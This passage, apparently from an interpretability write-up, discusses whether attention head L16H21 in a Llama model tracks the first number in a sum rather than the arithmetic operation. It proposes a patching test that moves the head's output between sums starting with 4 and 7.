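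Finally, a head may have a role other than carrying the operation. L16H21 was the leading head for clock times in Quirke's Llama. In the closely related Llama 3.1, the head with that number attends to the first number in a sum. If it does the same in Quirke's model, moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should not make the model add. A better test would take the head's output from a sum that starts with 4, insert it into one that starts with 7, and check whether the answer falls by 3. The position swap in the small symbol model was a test of this kind.
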